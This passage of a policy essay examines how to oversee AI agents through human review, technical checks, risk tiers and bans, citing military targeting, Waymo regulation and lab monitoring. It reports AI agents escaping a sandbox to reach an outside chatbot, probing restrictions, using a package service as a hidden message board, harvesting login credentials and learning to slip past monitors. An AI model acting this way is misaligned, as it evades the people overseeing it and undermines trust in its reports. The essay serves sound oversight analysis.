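The use of AI in war shows that requiring a human to decide can guarantee little. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. Maven's users face the same problem as anyone who has to approve a machine's proposals in large numbers, though Maven is not clearly an AI agent, because it supports people's decisions rather than pursuing a goal alone.

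The number of strikes alone isn't enough to judge whether the review was careful. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but a hundred officers who each worked ten hours could have given every target an hour, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war.

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that at least 123 children died. Estimates of the total death toll range from 150 to 175. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). President Trump had publicly blamed Iran before the Pentagon finished investigating.

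The reason for the strike is less certain. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had all contributed. AI was only one of the four factors they named, and the Pentagon has not published the review, so the headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" goes too far. Lawmakers demanded the review's release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but Newsweek found it still unreleased in late November.

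Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed a human made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that a human makes the final decision in such cases, but that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude played in this one.

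These accounts don't necessarily conflict. Maven could have recommended the site because its data were out of date, and an officer who saw the same data could have approved it. In that case, human review would not have caught the error without separate evidence, such as a recent photograph. But old intelligence can also lead people to bomb the wrong building without AI. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell how much Maven mattered, or how long anyone looked at this target.

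If the officials' account is right, the staffing cuts may be the most important detail for anyone writing an oversight law. Erfan describes a "gutted civilian-protection office" and an AI system that did work that used to take analysts hours. A military can keep a human in charge of every strike while removing the people who would have told that human the building was a school. The EU's AI Act would not prevent this, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

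### Which of the purchasing agent's goals human review suits

Legally requiring people to review contract summaries would achieve little, because the summaries are already easy to check and a mistake is unlikely to harm anyone outside the company.

Human review works best for the supplier comparison. The agent gives the buyer one draft order, she knows the market, and nothing happens until she signs. She would rarely reach a legal limit of 40 decisions a day. She should still look up some prices and delivery records herself, because an agent that relied on an old catalogue would give her outdated prices.

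If the agent takes 400 actions to cut costs by 10%, the buyer could approve every one and still not notice that nine suppliers ship through the same port. That is a bigger obstacle than the expense of review. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would take 100 hours and cost $6,000 at $60 an hour, while the agent's real saving in the earlier example was $350,000. The law would have to give the buyer time to review the plan and the pattern of decisions as well. It might also let her skip most of the routine orders, which would be a form of oversight by risk.

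If the goal is "improve our supply chain", a law can require the director to approve every step, but it can't define what counts as an improvement. Human review suits this goal only if the agent does no more than propose options.

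## What would governance by technical checks look like?

A law could also regulate the software that checks agents instead of requiring people to approve what agents do. Officials would decide where an agent may work and how well its checks must perform, then respond to test results, incident reports and alarms. Regulators already treat driverless cars roughly this way.

### Driverless cars as a precedent

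Nobody approves each lane change a Waymo makes, and anyone who tried would usually respond too late to prevent a crash. Performance data, recalls and limits on permits take the place of that approval.

In September 2026 Waymo compared its cars' crashes over 271 million driverless miles with those expected of human drivers over the same distance (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). It reported 841 fewer crashes that caused injuries, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 expected for human drivers.

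Waymo did that analysis itself, so an outside comparison is stronger evidence. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

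A recall addresses a particular defect. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. One update can correct a whole fleet, which training can't do for human drivers, but a bad update also reaches every car.

Permits limit where driverless cars can drive. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure, and another incident involved highway patrol vehicles, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the company's corrections had not solved the problem. The new restriction lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work.

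*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both the permit for carrying passengers and the one for driverless testing. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere else it had offered them: Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Its cars still drive on city streets, and it will continue testing with trained specialists, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). The order therefore brings people back only for the kind of driving the software got wrong.

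Waymo's good average safety record did not prevent its ban from California freeways, and it shouldn't have. The regulator needs both averages and incident reports, because an average can hide a recurring dangerous behavior and a handful of incidents can't show whether the cars are safer overall. But the DMV could act only after cars had driven into places where people were working. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the second freeway halt of the year.

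### Where the comparison breaks down

Governance by technical checks suits self-driving cars because people broadly agree on what a crash is, and the cars' crash rate per mile can be compared with that of human drivers. An agent told to "improve our supply chain" has no comparable unit of work or agreed definition of failure. A regulator could count the agent's payments to wrong accounts, but not the times the agent misjudged what would be an improvement.

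An agent's record in one place may also not predict how it will do in another. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. The first version lost money. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. It was doing the same job for different customers, who could talk it into bad decisions in a way that passengers can't with a Waymo self-driving car.

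Open-ended work also produces failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for long periods, whose persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. IT Brief New Zealand reports that earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one kept probing. OpenAI halted access, wrote new tests based on the failures, strengthened its monitoring and restored access with restrictions. This is close to a recall, so this part of the precedent applies better than the crash statistics do.

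Very rare harms are hard to measure, even for cars. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles of ordinary driving would produce about three deaths, too few for a reliable comparison. If the worst harm an agent could do has never happened, there is no rate to compare.

### Standards for the checks

Regulators can still set standards for the software that checks an agent's actions. They would need to limit both the share of harmful actions it misses and the share of harmless actions it stops, because a developer can easily improve one by letting the other get worse. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, for example, advertises a monitor for coding agents that, by the company's own figures, catches 93% of high-severity failures and stops fewer than 1% of harmless actions.

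A limit on the miss rate alone could favour the more harmful product. Suppose one agent attempts something harmful once in 1,000 actions and its check misses 1% of these attempts. Another does so once in 100,000 actions and its check misses 7%. The first lets through one harmful action in 100,000 and the second about one in 1.4 million, even though the second agent's check has seven times the miss rate. Regulators should therefore also limit the share of all an agent's actions that are harmful and get past its check, a measure comparable to the crash rate for cars.

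Testing software is much faster than testing people. An automated check might take an hour to process the 300 planted orders that would occupy 20 buyers for a year. An independent laboratory could write the test cases, keep them secret and replace them regularly, so that developers couldn't prepare for particular ones.

The rules also have to cover what happens after the test. Many checks give each action a risk score and block actions that score above a threshold. A company could pass with a strict threshold, then loosen it when users complain about interruptions. The law could require companies to have a second person approve any such change, record the old and new settings, and repeat the test before the change takes effect.

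Official standards don't yet set numerical limits for technical checks. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, including their security and identity, but NIST's standards are voluntary. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems partly because technical standards were unfinished. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to TensorFeed. It requires them to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which is much less specific than a maximum miss rate for a purchasing agent's payment check.

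### Emergency stops and safety cases

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes how the company protects models from training to release. The fullest account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment (how far the model behaves as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

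OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the jobs running models on the company's research computers. Once someone decides to stop a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. It works on the servers that run the model, so it can stop a job even if the researcher who wrote the job didn't include a way to stop it. If Control Room fails, output also stops.

A 35-second delay is short by human standards, but a large group of agents can do a lot in that time. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids flow. If each agent acted once every 30 seconds, the group would take more than 11,000 actions before the stop took effect. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

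Deciding to stop an AI agent can take far longer than stopping it. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company stopped the job only after two and a half hours. Its systems now stop a job automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar check that blocks escape attempts in test environments, ends the task and alerts a person.

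Automatic stops work best for events that are easy to define and almost never innocent, such as reaching the internet from a sealed environment or paying an account that isn't on the manufacturer's verified list.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to justify their safeguards in structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

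In a safety case for the purchasing agent, the company might claim that the agent can't send more than $50,000 a day to the wrong accounts. It would support this with the payment system's settings, test results and the measured speed of the emergency stop. It would also list what could make the claim false, such as an employee being able to edit the list of verified accounts without a second signature. An inspector can challenge each step of the argument, including whether the test cases resemble real mistakes, which a miss rate alone doesn't show.

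### Logs, identities and incident reports

After a failure, investigators need a record that neither the agent nor the company could have altered unnoticed. One common method adds a short code to each log entry, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's code. If someone changes entry 500, its code no longer matches, and recalculating it changes the code of every later entry. The company regularly sends the latest code to an outside body, so it can't recalculate all the codes unnoticed. The codes protect entries only once they are in the log, so a system separate from the agent has to write them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an internal service for storing software packages as a message board, which shows why agents shouldn't be able to write to the log.

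An identified agent carries a credential that identifies its operator and lists what it may do. Before accepting an order, a supplier's software could confirm that the manufacturer had authorised the agent to spend that much. The gym whose waitlist an agent altered could have seen that the request came from Andrew's agent and concerned somebody else's booking. Like a number plate, the credential helps people find whoever is responsible, but it doesn't make the agent better at its job.

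Regulators also need to hear about near misses. The DMV said it imposed the freeway ban because cars kept entering work zones. Waiting until one hit a worker would have been a poor way to regulate. Agents' near misses are harder to find because they can sit unread in a log. *The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which its models had reached real systems. The review missed a case in which a version of Claude had collected other organisations' login details. Anthropic found it only after searching about 481 million records.

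A duty to report known incidents is weak unless companies must also look for incidents. OpenAI says it searches for cases and lets any employee propose one for publication, but if staff disagree about publishing, an internal safety group decides. A law could take that decision away from the company by defining which incidents it must report and how soon.

### Anthropic's oversight figures

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to see how well developers oversee their own agents. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains one concern, that agents pass work to subagents and gradually take over more important decisions. Anthropic published its own figures for August, which *Anthropic公開AI發展測量工具 揭自動化、算力與代理監管* (林, 2026)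 summarises.

| Measure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Agents doing research and engineering | About 30,000 |
| Actions that a monitor reviews before they run | 100% |
| Decisions that the monitor blocks | About 1 in 47,000 |
| Activity records that a second monitor flags afterwards | 1 to 2 in 1,000 |
| High-priority flags that go to people | About 50 a week |

The block rate covers more than a billion decisions, so there were at least 21,000 blocks. Even if every block was a mistake, the false-alarm rate would be about 0.002%, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's early test of auto mode. But the table doesn't include a miss rate, and the number of blocks doesn't measure how many harmful actions got through.

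By these figures, a person has few decisions to make under this arrangement. One full-time reviewer could give each of the 50 weekly flags about 45 minutes, far more than a clerk who answers 200 approval prompts a day can give each prompt. That time is well spent only if the monitors flag the cases that need her review.

### Who pays when a check fails?

*Regulating AI Agents* describes a "many hands problem", in which responsibility is spread across the companies that develop a model, build it into an agent and use the agent. If the purchasing agent pays a fraudster, each company can blame another.

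OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, the services that host models, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. The paper deals with cybersecurity, but the same principle could apply to liability. The agent's developer would pay if its payment check performed worse than the certified rate, and the manufacturer would pay if it had switched the check off or let the agent add new accounts to the verified list. The logs would show which had happened.

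Passing the official test shouldn't give a developer complete protection from liability. If it did, a developer that knew its check missed a common kind of fraud would have no financial reason to fix the check until the test changed. A court could treat a passing result as evidence of reasonable care and still hold the developer liable for a weakness it knew about.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that developers evaluate their own checks. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that outsiders can't assess the monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI do after their internal agents have acted. Both companies test this monitoring with invented records of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these records, but not how many then pass later filters and reach a human reviewer.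 OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything employees flagged independently, which proves little if employees notice only obvious cases.

The detection rate for one stage can greatly overstate how many attacks the whole process catches. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of attacks, the filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of what reaches them. The company can truthfully advertise 90%, but the whole process catches about half. The paper recommends that companies test with realistic attacks and report the result at each stage, the share of activity they monitor and the delay before detection.

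Anthropic plans to embed independent evaluators with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes that legislation should include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Embedding evaluators is a good approach if the law guarantees their access and lets them publish what they find, because a company that only invites them can later withdraw the invitation.

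Agents may also learn to pass the test instead of avoiding harm. If a developer trains an agent against a monitor, the agent may learn which harmful actions the monitor doesn't detect. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping test cases secret and by not using the test monitor in training. Regulators can also compare test scores with incidents in ordinary use. If a check scores 99% in the laboratory but customers keep losing money, the regulator has good reason to distrust the test.

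Relying on one measure makes the problem worse. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on AI development based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but points out that this one doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the next stage. A developer could therefore use reinforcement learning to make its model much more capable while staying within a limit on pretraining loss.

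Checks can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier that Anthropic used to detect biological risks never ran on the system that collected feedback from its contractors. About 50,000 people had 133 million conversations there. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the logs that would have revealed the gap. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help.

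Companies also have a reason to let checks weaken deliberately, which is to save money. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The remedy is to test the checks continuously on the live system. If the manufacturer sent ten known bad orders through its payment check every day, it would discover within a day that someone had switched the check off. A gradual decline takes longer to detect. If the miss rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the company would need about 150 planted orders, or 15 days, for a good chance of noticing. It could also copy Control Room and have the agent stop whenever the check doesn't respond. These precautions take little effort and would have caught the contractor failure if Anthropic had applied them to that system, but someone still has to list every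 system that needs a check.

The remaining objection is that thresholds companies choose for themselves turn into public rules. SB 53 already requires developers to write their own safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while a separate internal framework may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI has also proposed common limits that developers could cross only after showing their safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. If the largest developers set that threshold, they may choose one that they already meet and smaller rivals can't.

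Developers can reply that they have most of the data, and that a regulator who ignored their thresholds would be guessing. That justifies starting from their thresholds, but a public body should still have to defend the threshold it adopts, publish the evidence, and review the threshold after a fixed period. Waymo, for example, supplies much of the evidence about its own cars, but the DMV decides when they can return to California's freeways.

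## What would governance by risk, or by limits on goals, look like?

Under governance by risk, people decide on an agent's dangerous actions and software handles the rest. California's freeway ban made a similar distinction, since it still let Waymo's cars drive themselves on city streets.

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, takes this approach in its principle on human oversight. People decide at the set points described earlier. Between those points, they can watch the agent, review its actions in batches or have AI models check them. Under graduated autonomy, the company can then drop some approvals as the agent proves reliable.

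### Two ways to set the level

Singapore's digital development agency, IMDA, gives companies more specific advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It asks them to estimate how likely an agent is to go wrong and how much harm it would do. Errors are more likely if the task is complex or the agent chooses its own steps. They do more harm if the agent can change records as well as read them, or if nobody can undo its actions. The company then picks one of four levels of human involvement, from approving every action to observing and perhaps auditing afterwards.

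For example, in one of IMDA's case studies, the business software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and an engineer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent is not allowed to handle the last 10%, which include security changes.

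Dayos's question about whether review is realistic can point either way. If people can't review thousands of password resets, that is a good reason to automate them. If they can't properly review a security change, that is a reason to keep the agent away from it. The manufacturer could sort its purchasing agent's actions in the same way:

| Action | Harm from a mistake | Can the company undo it? | Rule |
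|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder bolts from a current supplier | Small | Usually, by returning them | The agent acts, and a buyer audits a sample |
| Switch to a new supplier | Large | Partly, if the old supplier still has capacity | The agent recommends, and a buyer decides |
| Change the grade of steel | Possibly a recall | Not once customers have the parts | The agent may not do this |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, defines levels of autonomy by the user's role. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help, while a collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback on the agent's plans. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential, and an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.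 Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, so a developer can make a very capable agent that still asks before every action.

One proposal is for a third party to issue "autonomy certificates", which state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular setting. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher, and the certifier would run its own tests.

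A certificate could show that an agent will ask before it pays anyone, but not whether asking is enough, which depends on the size of the payment and on who answers. Feng and colleagues make the related point that an agent that can earn money only with a user's approval is about as risky as one that never asks if the user simply approves. The manufacturer therefore needs IMDA's kind of risk assessment even if every agent it buys has a certificate.

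### Who decides that an agent has earned trust?

Everyone close to the purchasing agent has a reason to loosen approval too soon. Its developer can sell more agents if they need less supervision, the manufacturer saves on wages, and the buyer gets fewer approval requests. IMDA leaves that decision to the company. Feng and colleagues suggest that government agencies, nonprofits such as METR or for-profit companies could issue certificates, but a for-profit certifier has a conflict of interest if developers choose and pay it.

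An internal decision is probably good enough when the company bears the harm, as long as the head of purchasing doesn't make it alone. The quality manager, who deals with the faulty parts, would be a better choice. When customers or strangers bear most of the harm, someone outside the company should decide.

The evidence matters as much as who judges it. A long record of approved orders partly reflects how carefully the buyer reads. If 1% of orders are bad and she catches 13.6% of them, as the testers did with dangerous commands, she rejects about 0.14% of orders for good reason. A company that used those rejections to estimate the agent's rate of bad orders would get about one-seventh of the true figure.

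IMDA warns that a low rate of human overrides may mean people are approving the agent's decisions without checking them. Under graduated autonomy, a company could take the same low rate as proof that the agent deserves more freedom. Planted errors would help show which is true, as would results that don't depend on the buyer, such as warehouse inspections.

Evidence also has to come from the kind of action in question. A thousand good bolt orders are weak evidence that the agent can choose a supplier well. When mistakes are harmful, looser approval requires a lot of evidence. To be 95% confident that fewer than one order in 1,000 is bad, the company needs about 3,000 orders in a row without a mistake. At 20 orders a day, that takes 150 working days, or about seven months, by which time the developer may well have replaced the model.

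Feng and colleagues propose "assisted evaluations", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and testers add human help until it succeeds often enough. This measures how much help the agent needs to pass, not how much supervision it needs to be safe. The agent that analysed the fruit flies, for example, passed its benchmark without help but could still need supervision.

Companies can also expand an agent's freedom in ways other than removing approvals. Singapore's Government Technology Agency first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies and plans to include contractors later. This gradual rollout limits the damage while the agency learns, but IMDA's account gives no error rate that the agents had to meet before the expansion. A company that wants agents to earn trust should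 set that rate beforehand, along with the rate at which it would restore approvals.

### When a simple task becomes complex

Suppose the manufacturer asks its agent to reorder 10,000 bolts, and the agent finds that the supplier has gone bankrupt. The agent now has to find another supplier, compare grades of steel and agree on a contract. If the manufacturer set the approval rules when assigning the task, the agent would do all of this under the rules for a reorder.

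Setting rules for actions instead of whole tasks solves much of this problem, because choosing a new supplier then needs approval no matter how the task began. But the system still has to recognise when an action needs approval. Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential, so the company shouldn't leave that judgment to the agent alone.

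IMDA recommends requiring approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, and also for unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also recommends blocking any new kind of action for which the company has no approval policy. The manufacturer's payment system could refuse payments to suppliers that aren't on its list, and other software could pause the agent when a task takes three times the usual number of steps.

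A task can still grow through steps that each look familiar. Monthly reorders, for example, might slowly commit the company to two years of stock. A limit on total outstanding orders would prevent this, but only if someone thought to set one in advance.

Blocking by default can also cause harm. If the buyer is asleep when the agent stops, the factory may run out of bolts. The company could let the agent buy one week's supply from an approved backup supplier while waiting for her. When the buyer returns, she should review both the action the agent wants approved and everything it has done since it learned of the bankruptcy.

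### When to reassess

IMDA recommends that companies define in advance which changes trigger a review. A small change to the agent's instructions might need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy might need a full one. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions might need an immediate new risk assessment. Worse performance, new regulations and a change in the business can also trigger a review.

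Certificates would be stricter. Feng and colleagues count an agent's instructions, model and tools among its technical specifications, so changing any of them could invalidate the certificate. The certifier could speed up renewal when the change is minor.

A small change to an agent's goal can make it much riskier. Changing "cut costs by 10%" to "cut costs by 20%" alters one character, but the agent may have to take much bigger risks with suppliers to reach the target. A change to the goal should therefore trigger a full review even if the model and tools stay the same. So should a new tool that lets the agent act where it could previously only advise. For example, an agent that compares suppliers could make mistaken purchases once it has access to the payment system.

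A new model is harder to handle because the company's trust is based on the old model's record. Repeating seven months of supervised orders after every update would be impractical. The company could instead keep several hundred past orders with known results, run each new model on them in a test environment, and have the buyer approve orders again for the first few weeks of real use. Its contract would also need to require the developer to announce updates, since a company that rents an agent may not otherwise notice them.

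Agents that keep notes between tasks can change without any update, so the company needs some reviews on fixed dates too.

### Duties for builders and deployers

This works only if the people at the decision points can understand and control the agent. Passi and Singh divide the work of making this possible between builders, who design agents, and deployers, the organisations that use them.

Builders have three duties in their scheme:

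- **Make the work traceable.** A user should be able to click on part of a result and see which steps produced it.
- **Make the agent easy to steer.** Builders should provide detailed settings and explain what each one does and when to use it.
- **Show what the user needs.** An expert on a high-stakes task may want every action, while a novice may need alerts and a simple summary.

Tracing is the most useful of these for the director who receives the report of a 10% saving, because she could click on the figure and find the postponed orders behind it. Passi and Singh also want users to see the agent's reasoning, but they warn elsewhere that agents' explanations of their own behaviour are often wrong. The link should therefore lead first to the recorded orders, and then to the agent's account of them.

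Deployers also have three duties:

- **Secure the right to investigate.** Before adopting an agent, the organisation should obtain access to its logs and the right to an independent assessment. It should also define what counts as an incident, including a sound-looking result from a bad method.
- **Give overseers authority and resources.** The organisation should name who can halt the agent, revoke its credentials, demand a rerun or contest a result, and treat this as part of their job.
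- **Organise oversight at every level.** Individual users need controls, teams need ways to pass problems upwards, and the organisation needs audits.

The duties depend on each other. A manufacturer can't investigate a bad order unless the builder's agent kept a usable log and someone has time to read it. These are only recommendations, so builders have little reason to follow them unless customers demand it. Large customers can write the duties into their contracts, but small ones usually have to accept the builder's terms, so they would benefit most from a law requiring them.

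### Narrower mandates

A company can also make oversight easier by giving the agent less to do. Bank of Singapore uses agents to draft memos on where its customers' wealth came from. According to IMDA, the agents extract information, draft text and check it, but they can't start work on their own or make the final decision. Terminal 3, a data privacy company, limits its payroll agent further. Each month the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employees' records the agent may use and the most it may pay in total. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

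The manufacturer could similarly replace "improve our supply chain" with "find three suppliers for this bolt and get a quote from each". The buyer can check the result. Narrow goals like this exclude the worst ideas, but they also exclude some of the best, such as a different design that needs no bolt.

They also take work to write. Passi and Singh report that in a small experiment at the fly lab, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions than with detailed ones. But the detailed version cost more to run, and the scientists had to supply much of the method themselves.

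Several narrow agents can also recreate the problems of a broad one, so someone still has to oversee how they work together. IMDA advises against a single "all-powerful" agent but warns that agents with different goals can conflict. If one agent cuts the stock of bolts while another switches to a slower supplier, the factory may run out of bolts even though each agent succeeded at its own task.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

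Some researchers would stop developers from building the most autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by four researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that the risk to people rises as they give up more control. The researchers reviewed agent products, industry surveys and earlier studies, then considered how autonomy affects values such as accuracy, safety and privacy.

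Some risks come from the underlying model and exist at every level of autonomy, but more autonomy makes them worse. A model that only answers questions can give a wrong answer. One that chooses tools can choose the wrong tool, and if it controls many steps, an error in one can spoil the next. Security failures can also spread, because an attacker who hijacks an agent may steal confidential information, then use it to damage the user's finances and find new victims. People who trust the agent too much will be slower to notice these failures.

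They conclude that developers shouldn't build systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because such systems could override human control. They think semi-autonomous agents offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

The review is qualitative and doesn't measure how often agents at each level cause harm. It gives good reasons to expect risk to rise with autonomy, but it can't show at which level the risk outweighs the benefits. Its argument is strongest for the highest level of autonomy, where people would have no reliable way to correct a mistake.

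A law would also need a clearer definition of full autonomy. The paper's table of levels describes a fully autonomous agent as one that creates and executes new code, which coding agents do routinely. The phrase "beyond predefined constraints" would exempt coding agents that stay inside a sandbox. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy as developing one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. An unsupervised agent that decides for itself what would improve a supply chain might meet that definition without writing any code. This second definition is more useful for governing goals because it covers what the agent is trying to do.

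### Lost benefits and enforcement

One objection to a ban is that it would sacrifice real benefits. The Hugging Face researchers acknowledge some, such as an agent helping a blind person on a busy staircase. Feng and colleagues think the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but they describe two exceptions. Human involvement may make the result worse when information is too complex for people to follow, and an agent in a closed environment may be acceptable because its actions can't affect the outside world.

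Waymo's safety record also suggests that removing people from individual decisions can prevent injuries. But driving a passenger to an address is a narrow goal with a measurable failure rate, so the record is weak support for doing the same when goals are open-ended. It better supports limiting a ban to settings where failure would be severe and hard to measure, such as weapons or power grid control.

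The stronger objection is that such limits would be hard to enforce. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* includes a table of levels in which the example code for a fully autonomous agent is two short commands, one to create code and one to run it. The same model can be used in a cautious agent or a reckless one, and anyone with access to the model can write the software around it. A user can also split a forbidden goal into 20 permitted ones. To catch this, regulators would have to read everyone's instructions, which they can't do and few people would want.

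Regulators can inspect a power company and require it to keep agents with open-ended goals away from its control systems. Banks can refuse payments from agents without suitable credentials. Bans on what agents can access in particular settings are therefore easier to enforce than bans on what people ask them to do.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how long a ban should last. Adewumi and colleagues reject a time limit because they think some of their arguments will always hold. Dayos plans to reconsider its forbidden tasks as safeguards improve. A ban that the government must review against published evidence seems better suited to technology that changes this fast, as long as the ban stays in force when a review is late.

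### Withholding release

A developer can prevent customers from giving a model any goals by not releasing it. The company may still use the model internally, which carries its own risks. AI research is among the most complex goals given to agents, and the agent that contacted an outside chatbot in September did so while OpenAI was still training it. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals and careless customers, but denies outsiders its benefits and makes independent testing harder. A company that uses the model heavily itself also gains an advantage that nobody else can examine.

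Still, a developer can't take back a model once people have downloaded its weights. Withholding the model keeps the option to release it later, and is a sensible way to gain time as long as the developer limits what the model does inside the company and lets independent evaluators test it.

### The four arrangements compared

Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. *Levels of Autonomy* (2024) proposes using an agent's level of autonomy to help decide who is liable for it, with the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a case study. This could mean holding the user mainly responsible while she approves each action, and the developer increasingly responsible as the agent acts without her.

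The liability column below shows where responsibility could reasonably fall under each arrangement, which may differ from current law.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What is measured | Who is liable | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | People approve or supervise the agent's actions | Planted errors that reviewers catch, and the time they have | The company using the agent | Reviewers approve by reflex or lack the expertise to judge |
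| Technical checks | Officials set standards, and software allows or blocks actions | Miss rates, false alarms and incidents | The developer if a check underperforms, or the user company if it switched the check off | The check misses harms that nobody tested for, or stops working unnoticed |
| Division by risk | The company or a certifier sorts the actions, and people decide the riskiest | Reliability for each kind of action | The company for how it sorted them, and the developer for how it said the agent would behave | Someone misjudges a risk or loosens approval too soon |
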